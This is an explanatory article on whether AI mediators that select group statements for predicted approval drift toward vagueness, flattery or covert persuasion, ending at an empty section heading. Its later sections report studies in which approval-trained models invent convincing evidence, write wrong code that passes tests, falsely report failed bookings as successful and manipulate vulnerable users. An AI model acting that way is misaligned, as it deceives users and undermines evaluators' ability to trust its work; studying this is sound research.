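# Does training AI mediators to win approval make them vague, flattering or persuasive?

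## How an AI mediator is built to win approval

An AI mediator is a language model system that turns a group's written opinions into a group statement, a short text proposed as the group's common ground and meant for its approval. The members usually disagree. Each writes to the system privately, and they need not meet or talk. Researchers have built such systems largely with citizens' assemblies in mind, where a small representative sample of the public works through a policy question together. Assemblies are expensive and small, and no human facilitator could draft a text from a thousand separate opinions. Online platforms such as Pol.is already handle large groups, but their users vote on short statements written by other users, whereas an AI mediator writes the text itself.

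The best-known AI mediators of this kind are two systems from the AI laboratory DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier one, and *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Both systems pick the text that a model predicts participants will approve of most. A text can win approval by being accurate, but perhaps also by being vague, flattering or persuasive, so much depends on exactly how the systems pick it.

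### From three opinions to one statement

Bakker and colleagues print an example they drew at random from the divisive questions with three opinions. The question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another supported lower limits, saying that fast driving pollutes more and barely shortens journeys, and that fewer people would die. The third was mostly content with the current limits and liked the reduced ones around schools and parks.

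The system's statement began "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate". It then called for stricter enforcement in areas with many pedestrians, such as near schools, and for more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

The statement is sensible, and all three participants could plausibly accept it, but it doesn't quite match what they wrote. The second participant wanted lower limits, but in the statement "we" are content with the current ones. It turns that participant's point about pollution into a topic for public education, which nobody in the group had proposed. It also omits the first participant's wish for a lower limit in built-up areas.

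A pipeline of two models produced the statement. Participants were in online groups of four or five, and each had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The system sometimes left out one or two opinions on purpose, which is why the example has three. A writing model then received the question and the opinions in one prompt. The model was a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It produced 16 candidate statements, which differed because sampling is partly random and because the system shuffled the order of the opinions each time.

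The second model, the reward model, scored the candidates. It took the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate statement, and produced a score that was higher when that participant seemed more likely to agree. With five participants and 16 candidates, this gave 80 scores. A formula called a welfare function then combined each candidate's five scores into one group score, which in the main version was a plain average. Participants saw the candidate with the highest group score.

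Engineers call this best-of-N selection. The writing model produces N candidates, and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted score. When N is 16, the reward model scores that candidate higher, on average, than about 94% of what the writing model would produce for that question.

### How the reward model learns what people endorse

Endorsement here means how strongly a participant says they agree with a group statement, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Tessler and colleagues asked participants, "do you personally agree with this statement?" Predicted endorsement is a model's estimate of a participant's answer, based on their written opinion and made before they have read the statement. Tessler and colleagues call this model a personalized reward model because its estimate differs from one participant to the next.

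For the 2022 system, each participant in the training sessions rated six candidate statements per question. Bakker and colleagues turned those ratings into pairs and discarded any pair with ratings within a point of each other. They then trained the reward model to predict which statement in a pair the participant had preferred, given that participant's opinion. The final reward model used about 10,400 pairs. Some pairs included statements that the writing model had drafted without the rater's opinion, so the data also covered people whose views the system had left out.

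The usual way to get from such choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that the Habermas Machine's reward model also uses. If statements A and B have scores r(A) and r(B) for a given participant, the chance that this participant prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two statements have equal scores, the predicted chance that a participant prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises a statement's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model until these percentages fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 3 means that the participant would probably like the statement better than one with a score of 2, not that they would rate it "3 out of 7".

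That is a problem for the averaging step, which adds one person's points to another's. Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that the points were comparable.

### What the Habermas Machine changed

Tessler and several of the same colleagues later called that assumption questionable in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), adding that it may favor participants who overstate how much they like or dislike an option. The Habermas Machine therefore keeps only the order of the scores. Its reward model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates, and the system uses those rankings to run a simulated election by the Schulze method.

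The Schulze method compares the candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats every other one wins. If the results form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the method looks at chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest victory. It elects the candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

Switching from average scores to an election can change the winner. Suppose three participants have predicted scores of 2, 2 and −3 for one statement and 1, 1 and 1 for another. The averages are about 0.3 and 1, so the 2022 system would choose the second statement. In an election, the first would win by two votes to one, and the third participant's strong dislike would count no more than a mild one. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the Schulze method because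 it lets a slight majority override a minority. Other voting rules protect minorities better but have their own drawbacks.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because sixteen drafts from one model often resemble each other, and under many voting rules near-copies split their supporters' votes. The Schulze method prevents this when every voter treats the copies alike, but Chooi and colleagues point out that the guarantee is brittle when the copies are only similar.

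The machine runs the whole procedure several times, typically producing four winning statements for participants to rank. The Schulze method then picks one, this time using their actual rankings. With 16 drafts per run, four runs produce 64 drafts, of which participants read four. They then write critiques of the overall winner, and the machine drafts revised statements in the same way.

The new reward model is much smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters. It learned from participants' rankings of statements and also from their ratings of quality, so its scores may not reflect agreement alone.

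### Where approval enters

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers from a language model, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A training algorithm then gradually adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The method suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness. It also simplifies people's preferences by reducing them to a single score. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a teaching text on the method, points out that the theory behind such a score requires consistent preferences, whereas real ones change over time, depend on framing, are sometimes circular and have several dimensions.

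Researchers fine-tuned (further trained) the writing models of both mediators, the 2022 system and the Habermas Machine, on statements that participants had rated high in quality. Neither mediator went through reinforcement learning against predicted approval. In the 2022 study, participants rated each statement's quality separately from whether they agreed with it, and the instructions defined quality as clarity, coherence and a justified position. Bakker and colleagues kept the statements with high average ratings. (Their main text puts the bar at 6 out of 7, their appendix at above 5 for the training data.) They left agreement out of this filter because they wanted drafts with a variety of stances for the later ranking to choose from.

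So approval acts through the reward model, which was trained on it, and through the selection step, which applies it. Calling such a mediator "trained for approval" is imprecise, and this affects how much harm to expect, because best-of-N selection can only pick from what the writing model already tends to produce. If all 16 drafts on speed limits commit to a definite policy, the winner does too. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, could push the writing model toward sentences it would otherwise almost never write.

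The separation between approval and quality is not quite complete. In the second round of data collection, participants rated statements that the reward model had already picked, so some of the fine-tuning text was filtered for approval before it was filtered for quality. Bakker and colleagues also concede that people may use "quality" as a stand-in for agreement. They compare their procedure to expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model trains repeatedly on the best of its own output, except that "best" here meant well written.

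Selection is also limited to the candidates it is given. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that a vote on finished statements gives the language model control of the agenda, because the model determines which statements are on the ballot. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism to make its candidates diverse or representative, beyond a check for exact duplicates.

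### Faithful representation and three ways to miss it

A group statement is a faithful representation if it accurately reports what participants think, including where they disagree. For the speed-limit group, such a statement could be: "Two of us would not change the higher limits, but one of those two would cut the 30 mph limit in built-up areas. The third would lower limits generally, to reduce pollution and deaths."

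Neither system has a component that scores how accurately a draft reports the participants' opinions. The writing model has all the opinions in its prompt, but its training examples were chosen because they were well written. The reward model takes in one opinion at a time, so misreporting a second participant's opinion doesn't lower a statement's score for the first. The human raters of 2022 could not easily have caught such errors during training, because the rating screen reminded them of their own opinion but not of anyone else's. Tessler and colleagues do ask in 2026 for a reward model that ranks "fairly and faithfully", but they mean that it should predict each person's ranking correctly, which would still measure endorsement rather than accuracy.

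Training for approval may still help a mediator represent people's views accurately, because people have reason to give a low rating to a text that gets their own view wrong, and the reward model learns from those ratings. Tessler and colleagues add that participants may endorse a statement that doesn't match their view because they think it a fair outcome of the discussion, and that a group statement can set out a range of opinions. The worry is that a mediator could get the same score in easier ways. Three come up most often, and an invented sentence about speed limits can illustrate each.

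A statement is vague if it leaves open which concrete actions it supports or rules out. For example, people who would cut every speed limit and people who would cut none could all sign "Speed limits should suit the road and the people who live beside it." Builders of these systems have themselves raised concerns about vagueness. Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements". In July 2026, Low and Duys made a similar complaint in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* about their own platform, Habermolt, where AI agents stand in for their users and rank one another's proposals. They compared the process to a popularity contest that produces statements nobody objects to and that may be of little use.

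Sycophancy is telling people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic mediator might write, "Everyone here has thought about this with unusual care, and every view in the group is sound." The group's views on speed limits contradict each other, so they cannot all be sound, and the statement contains nothing about roads. It could still raise the score if participants in the training sessions preferred statements that complimented them.

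Quiet persuasion means raising endorsement by moving participants' opinions toward the text without disclosing that aim. For example, a participant who was content with the present speed limits might read "Once people see how few minutes a higher speed saves, most find lower limits reasonable," shift a little, and then report agreement. The sentence is an argument for lower limits presented as a report of common ground, and a rating made after reading it can't be used to tell whether the text matched the participant's opinion or changed it. An open argument for lower limits would not be a failure, because changing one's mind is a normal part of deliberation.

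Neither team set out to persuade anybody. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), which reuses the 2022 mediator, stresses that its training promoted no particular viewpoint. But Bakker and colleagues listed manipulative argument among the risks of systems that can persuade. A reward model could learn to reward such argument without anyone intending it, because it learns from judgments people made after reading, including any that the reading had changed.

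## The argument that approval and faithful representation come apart

A participant who rates a group statement 6 out of 7 may have several reasons at once. The text may express their view well. It may also be nicely written or compliment the group, and reading it may have changed their mind. The theoretical case against selecting for approval starts by treating the rating as a sum of these influences:

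rating = representation + pleasantness + opinion shift + noise

In this sum, representation is how well the text fits the view the participant held before reading it. Pleasantness covers polish, tone and praise. Opinion shift is the part of the rating that exists only because the text moved the participant toward the view it expresses, and noise is everything else, such as misreading or fatigue. Real ratings may not add up this neatly (praise may irritate someone whose view the text gets wrong), but the sum makes the argument easy to follow. A mediator that picks the statement with the highest total favors statements that score high on any part, and the total doesn't show which part that was.

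Vagueness has no separate term because it affects approval through representation. Each participant can find that a noncommittal text represents their view acceptably, even though an outsider could learn almost nothing from it about what any of them thinks.

Bakker and colleagues concede that they don't know exactly why participants preferred their system's statements. Those statements also received more of the top ratings for quality, so good writing may explain part of the preference.

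### An invented example

Suppose three people hold views much like those of the speed-limit group. One wants a lower limit in built-up areas, one wants lower limits generally, and one wants no change. A mediator has four drafts to choose from. The ratings below are invented, and they include half points because they are predictions.

| Draft | Three ratings | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific compromise: 20 mph in built-up areas, no other change | 6, 5, 3 | 4.67 | 3 |
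| A vague text: "Speed limits should suit the road and the people who live beside it" | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The compromise, plus praise for the group's thoughtfulness | 6.5, 5.5, 3.5 | 5.17 | 3.5 |
| The compromise, with a one-sided argument for it | 6, 6, 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Three of the drafts propose the same policy. Praise adds half a point to everyone's rating. The one-sided argument has no effect on the first participant, who already agreed, but it moves the second by one point and the third by one and a half.

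A mediator that picks the text with the highest mean rating, as the 2022 system did, chooses the persuasive text. One that picks the highest minimum rating, to protect the least satisfied participant, chooses the vague text. The plain compromise comes last under both rules. The persuasive text would also win a pairwise election like the one inside the Habermas Machine. It beats the vague and flattering texts by two votes to one, and the plain compromise by two votes with one tie. Other aggregation rules would start from the same ratings, though they would weigh them differently.

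The result depends on the numbers, and someone would have to measure whether real vague texts earn fives. A better compromise, with ratings of 6, 6 and 5, would have won on the mean and tied with the vague text on the minimum. Praise and persuasion therefore matter most when the available drafts represent people about equally well, which may be common if every draft comes from the same writing model.

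### What selection does to each part

Four hand-picked drafts can't show what selection does in general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the simplest general result. It considers a score that equals an answer's true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then raises both the true value and the noise, in proportion to their variances.

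The same arithmetic works when ratings have more parts. Suppose ratings of a mediator's drafts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and that representation accounts for 60% of the variance, pleasantness for 30% and opinion shift for 10%. The highest-rated of 16 drafts would on average score about 1.77 points above the mean, with about 1.06 points coming from representation, 0.53 from pleasantness and 0.18 from opinion shift.

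In this simple case, selecting harder for approval improves every part of the score, including representation, though the score overstates how well the winning draft represents people. Representation falls only if a draft can become more pleasant or persuasive by giving up accuracy, for example by dropping an unpopular commitment.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula that doesn't assume independent parts. For best-of-N selection, the average amount of any trait in the chosen text changes by

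N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the writing model's possible drafts that score no higher than the draft in question. The power N−1 gives nearly all the weight to the top scorers. With 16 drafts, the weight is about 0.46 for a draft at the 95th percentile and 0.00003 for one at the median. The covariance is positive if drafts with more of the trait tend to be the ones with high weights.

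Selection therefore increases flattery if the top-scoring drafts are more flattering than the others, and reduces it if they are less flattering. If the drafts hardly differ in flattery, selection has little effect on it. There is also a limit to how common selection can make a rare trait. If one draft in a hundred is flattering, and a flattering draft always wins, the best of 16 drafts will be flattering about 15% of the time.

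Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions where the user had stated a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they ran best-of-N selection, sycophancy increased with N on those questions and decreased with N on questions where the corrections scored higher on average. Whether selecting for approval increases flattery therefore depends on the question and on what the reward model learned from its raters.

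More data won't necessarily remove a tilt toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues analyze an idealized reward model with unlimited training data and find that it still has the tilt, because it reproduces what raters prefer. They conjecture that the tilt is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since people tend to favor answers that match their own beliefs. Participants in the mediator studies were in that position. The analogy is limited, though, because this preference is a bias on factual questions but is largely what the rating should measure when the question is about the rater's own opinion.

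### How persuasion gets into the training data

Persuasion can still influence the reward model through the ratings it was trained on, even though the model is given only the opinion that a participant wrote beforehand.

Suppose a participant writes that the present speed limits are fine, then reads a statement that argues for lower ones. The argument half convinces them, so they rate the statement 5, though they would have rated it 3 if their opinion hadn't changed. The training record pairs their original opinion with the 5. From many such records, the model learns that people who write this kind of opinion tend to rate this kind of statement highly. When it later scores new drafts, it scores persuasive ones higher for changes of mind that haven't happened yet. It can't learn to subtract the effect of persuasion because the records don't include the ratings people would have given if their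 opinions hadn't changed.

Two features of the 2022 data probably weaken this effect. The model learned from pairs of statements that the same person had rated on the same question, so a shift that raised both ratings equally would cancel out, and only differences in persuasiveness would affect training. Bakker and colleagues also showed each participant the statements one at a time in random order. If an early statement changed someone's mind, the change could carry over to the ratings of later ones, making it harder to link a particular text to its effect. Some of the signal could still remain across thousands of pairs.

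### Preferences that the system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the general form of this problem. Standard methods describe a person's preferences with one fixed reward function, which scores each action of an AI system. In the paper's model, the function depends on the person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. A person may then score the same action differently before and after the system influences them, so the designer has to decide which score counts.

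In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one +100. If the designer adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, converting him is the better choice when there are at least three steps. If only his final judgment counts, converting him is the best choice even when there is just one step.

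Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to the final-judgment case, because raters compare answers after reading them. They argue that, without special precautions, such training may push a model to win raters over by any available means, including flattering them, sounding authoritative and hiding information. People also rate group statements after reading them. Having an AI mediator produce a single text instead of holding a long conversation does little to prevent this, because one text is enough to influence a rater.

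One fix is to judge the outcome by the person's initial preferences. For a mediator, that would mean checking the text against the opinions participants wrote beforehand. Carroll and colleagues call the drawback of this approach lock-in. A mediator would get no credit for a text that people came to accept by thinking about it.

The fix also leaves some incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences urges him to become a poet, and his preferences change as a result.

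The paper compares eight objectives of this kind and finds a flaw in each. Some reward influence that people may not want, and others are so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing. The most careful objective allows an action only if every version of the person, influenced or not, considers it at least as good as having no AI system. In Bob's case, only inaction passes that test. The researchers built these small examples to show that each objective can fail, so the examples don't indicate how often a real mediator would fail.

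### Overoptimization

The argument so far has treated predicted endorsement as if it were actual endorsement. But a reward model makes mistakes, and selecting for high scores favors the mistakes that raise them. Overoptimization means raising a score so far that what it was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

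The classic demonstration is a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, now mostly of historical interest because it used models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the large model. As they optimized further, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

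They attribute the fall mainly to optimization producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Hard optimization will then produce answers far longer than any in that data, and the rule no longer holds for them. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The 2022 mediator had about 10,400, although predicting political agreement may be a harder task.

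*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

A decline is not inevitable, however. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward model's errors are independent of the true value and extreme errors are rare enough, harder optimization can raise the true value without limit. If extreme errors are more common (heavy-tailed), the highest scores come mostly from huge errors, and the true value may end up no higher than without optimization. They examined two reward models, and the scores looked more like the case where extreme errors are rare. They also warn that the errors are probably not independent in practice. Independence seems doubtful for mediators too, since a draft can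 gain approval by leaving out something true.

All of this concerns the gap between predicted and actual ratings. In the 2022 experiment, the large model's score counted as the truth by definition, and Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is leaving out any mismatch between what raters choose and what they really want. For an AI mediator, that mismatch is the gap between endorsement and faithful representation. Better data and bigger reward models can make predicted ratings more accurate, but pleasantness and opinion shift would still affect the ratings, because a reward model that predicted every rating perfectly would also predict the parts that come from them.

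### How hard a mediator selects

Researchers usually measure optimization pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here it measures how far the texts that a system shows people differ, as a distribution, from the texts that its writing model produces without selection. It is zero if the system shows the first draft it writes. For best-of-N selection the usual formula is

KL = ln N − (N−1)/N,

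in units called nats. It comes from the fact that choosing the best of N makes a draft at score percentile U more likely by a factor of N × U^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning drafts gives the formula.

The formula gives about 1.8 nats for 16 drafts and about 2.5 nats for 32 drafts, the number Tessler and colleagues use as an example in their 2026 paper. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound and not always the exact value. The true figure is lower if, for instance, the writing model often produces the same text twice.

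These are small numbers. Each doubling of N adds roughly 0.7 nats, so 10 nats takes about 60,000 drafts. Gao and colleagues went that far to test their formula for best-of-N selection, which they had fitted on runs with up to 1,000 drafts. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score is

R = d × (α − β × d).

α reflects the early gains and β reflects the damage that builds up later, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β). Both constants depend on the reward model, so we can't infer from that experiment where a mediator's score would peak.

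*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. In its theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or ln M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Raising the KL divergence above ln M risks overoptimization and yields no further gain. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater, closely matched the predicted dependence on M.

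For 10,400 comparisons, ln M is about 9.2, far above 1.8, which suggests the 2022 mediator operated well below this limit. However, the full theory lowers the limit when the model learns little about one question from comparisons about another, and Aouad and colleagues did not estimate that effect for political opinions.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N selection can. Best-of-N selection can make a given text at most N times as common. In reinforcement learning, each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate. In the 2022 experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty to limit it. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more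 of it for the same improvement.

Weak optimization for approval can still pick the wrong text. In the invented example, choosing among four drafts was enough, which by the formula is at most about 0.6 nats. Keeping optimization weak mainly protects against strange texts that exploit a reward model's errors. It protects much less against ordinary texts that people really rate highly for reasons other than accuracy.

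### Why the damage may be smaller

A chatbot flatters one user at a time, but an AI mediator writes one text for people who disagree, so telling one side that it is right will annoy the other. If a sentence raises three of five ratings by half a point and lowers the other two by a full point, the average falls by 0.1.

Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts, builds this protection into its scoring. It relies on bridging, which means support from people who usually disagree with each other. A statistical model separates out the part of each rating that comes from a match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, and the system shows a note only if it scores high enough without that part.

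Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, nonetheless warn that having AI systems write notes to maximize such scores could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which notes persuade raters without being accurate, and to a single bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. A divided audience thus makes it hard to flatter one side, but it doesn't stop a text from praising everyone, and it may encourage vagueness.

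Ratings also partly reflect how well a text represents people's views. In the 2022 study, the people whose opinions the system had secretly left out agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The two groups' ratings of quality hardly differed. So participants noticed, on average, when a text ignored their view, and their agreement measured something besides good writing. But the gap is modest, and in the invented example, praise that raised a rating by half a point would cancel it.

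The term for opinion shift needs the most care, because it also counts changes of mind made for good reasons. If the persuasive draft in the example had contained an accurate account of accident figures instead of a one-sided argument, the ratings could have been the same 6, 6 and 4.5, and choosing that draft might have been right. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that changing the story in their own examples can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same. They add that influence is the whole purpose of some systems, such as teaching assistants and therapy chatbots.

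Judging a shift in opinion therefore requires information that the rating doesn't contain, such as whether the reasons were true and whether the text presented them openly as reasons. Tessler and colleagues hold that a mediator should not manipulate participants into agreement, and note that people who used the Habermas Machine almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint. This is some evidence that the machine didn't use heavy-handed persuasion, but people can only report pressure they notice.

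## Experiments on models trained for approval

Experimenters can't tell from ratings alone why a text won approval, so they use tasks where they can measure accuracy separately, such as questions with a known answer. Most experiments so far have studied assistants that serve one person at a time, so it is unclear how much their findings apply to a text written for a group.

### What raters reward

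The finding that human ratings favor agreement goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

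No single feature made more than about a 6-percentage-point difference to an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues also ran best-of-N selection, the method that AI mediators use, with the reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2. As they selected from more candidate answers, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they gave the same reward model an added prompt in which the user asked for truthful answers, it picked more truthful ones. The writing model could therefore produce more truthful answers than the reward model picked without that prompt.

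In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues published a much larger retest, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with a user is often right, so they sorted comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

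| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Crowdworkers made the HH-RLHF comparisons. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment contains choices from people in five countries, collected to study diverse values.

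Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because it appears where the user was right. But people also leaned toward agreement on contested moral claims in all three collections, and those claims are the closest match to the questions an AI mediator handles. The strength of this preference varied a lot, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute partly to who the raters were and what the researchers asked them to judge. The second factor matters for AI mediators because their builders choose what to ask raters.

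### More convincing without being more accurate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion parameters, then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the output from before and after training.

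The readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers tried both a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a specific one trained on people's judgments of similar answers. They didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, which was close to how their evaluators checked code.

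| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong output judged correct, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was mostly unearned. Evaluators also became worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. With the specific reward, their overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. They hadn't put in less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

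The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Before training, the reading model also invented evidence for wrong answers, but some of it was nonsensical, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was more plausible and the arguments were consistent. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

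When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of approval, accuracy did improve, and wrong output misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval signal was the cause, not reinforcement learning in general.

The models were small, and one was built on Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Current models get far more of these questions right, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people are misled today. The study also covered only two kinds of task, with short time limits and yes-or-no judgments.

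*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split with different measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, up 48% on the baseline, but misleading language also increased. On questions designed to test political neutrality, weasel words (phrases such as "many people feel" that avoid a definite claim) rose by around 9.8% and empty rhetoric by around 6.1%. These increases are modest but direct evidence that training for approval can make political text less definite.

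### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Wen and colleagues' models had no information about the people who would judge them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model can tell something about its rater. This is the situation of a chatbot that a company trains on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. (OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it was too flattering.)

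The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like chats, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to steal, take drugs or act violently. It learned to respond to failed bookings by reporting success or talking the user out of the trip. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

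At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reran the therapy chats with a small share of exploitable users, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

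Williams and colleagues then tried two fixes. First, they mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training material. This improved the model's scores on public safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy chats. Second, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped making false claims about failed bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

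Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. These models are also old now, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when some raters are exploitable, but not how common such raters are.

### Advice in personal conflicts

The closest case to mediation is a chatbot that advises one party to a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on such advice with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o.

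According to the instructions in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version of the model in the live chats treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other treated them as the opposite.

Participants rated the flattering advice 9–15% higher in quality, trusted its source more and were more willing to use it again. But the flattering advice also made them surer that they were right, and their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was 28%, 21% and 10% lower in the three experiments. The 10% drop, about half a point on a seven-point scale, came from the live chats about real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read flattering advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

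A developer choosing the higher-rated of the two versions would have picked the one that made reconciliation less likely. Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The effects were stronger among participants who saw the adviser as objective. This is a concern for AI mediators because people may expect them to be neutral.

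The study compared an adviser that took the user's side with one that told the user they were wrong. A good mediator would do neither, and some of the difference in ratings may come from people's dislike of criticism. The researchers did not include a neutral adviser, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. All the participants lived in the United States. The study also didn't train any model for approval, so it shows what raters reward, while the evidence on how training with such rewards changes a model comes from Wen and Williams.

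### Larger models and longer training

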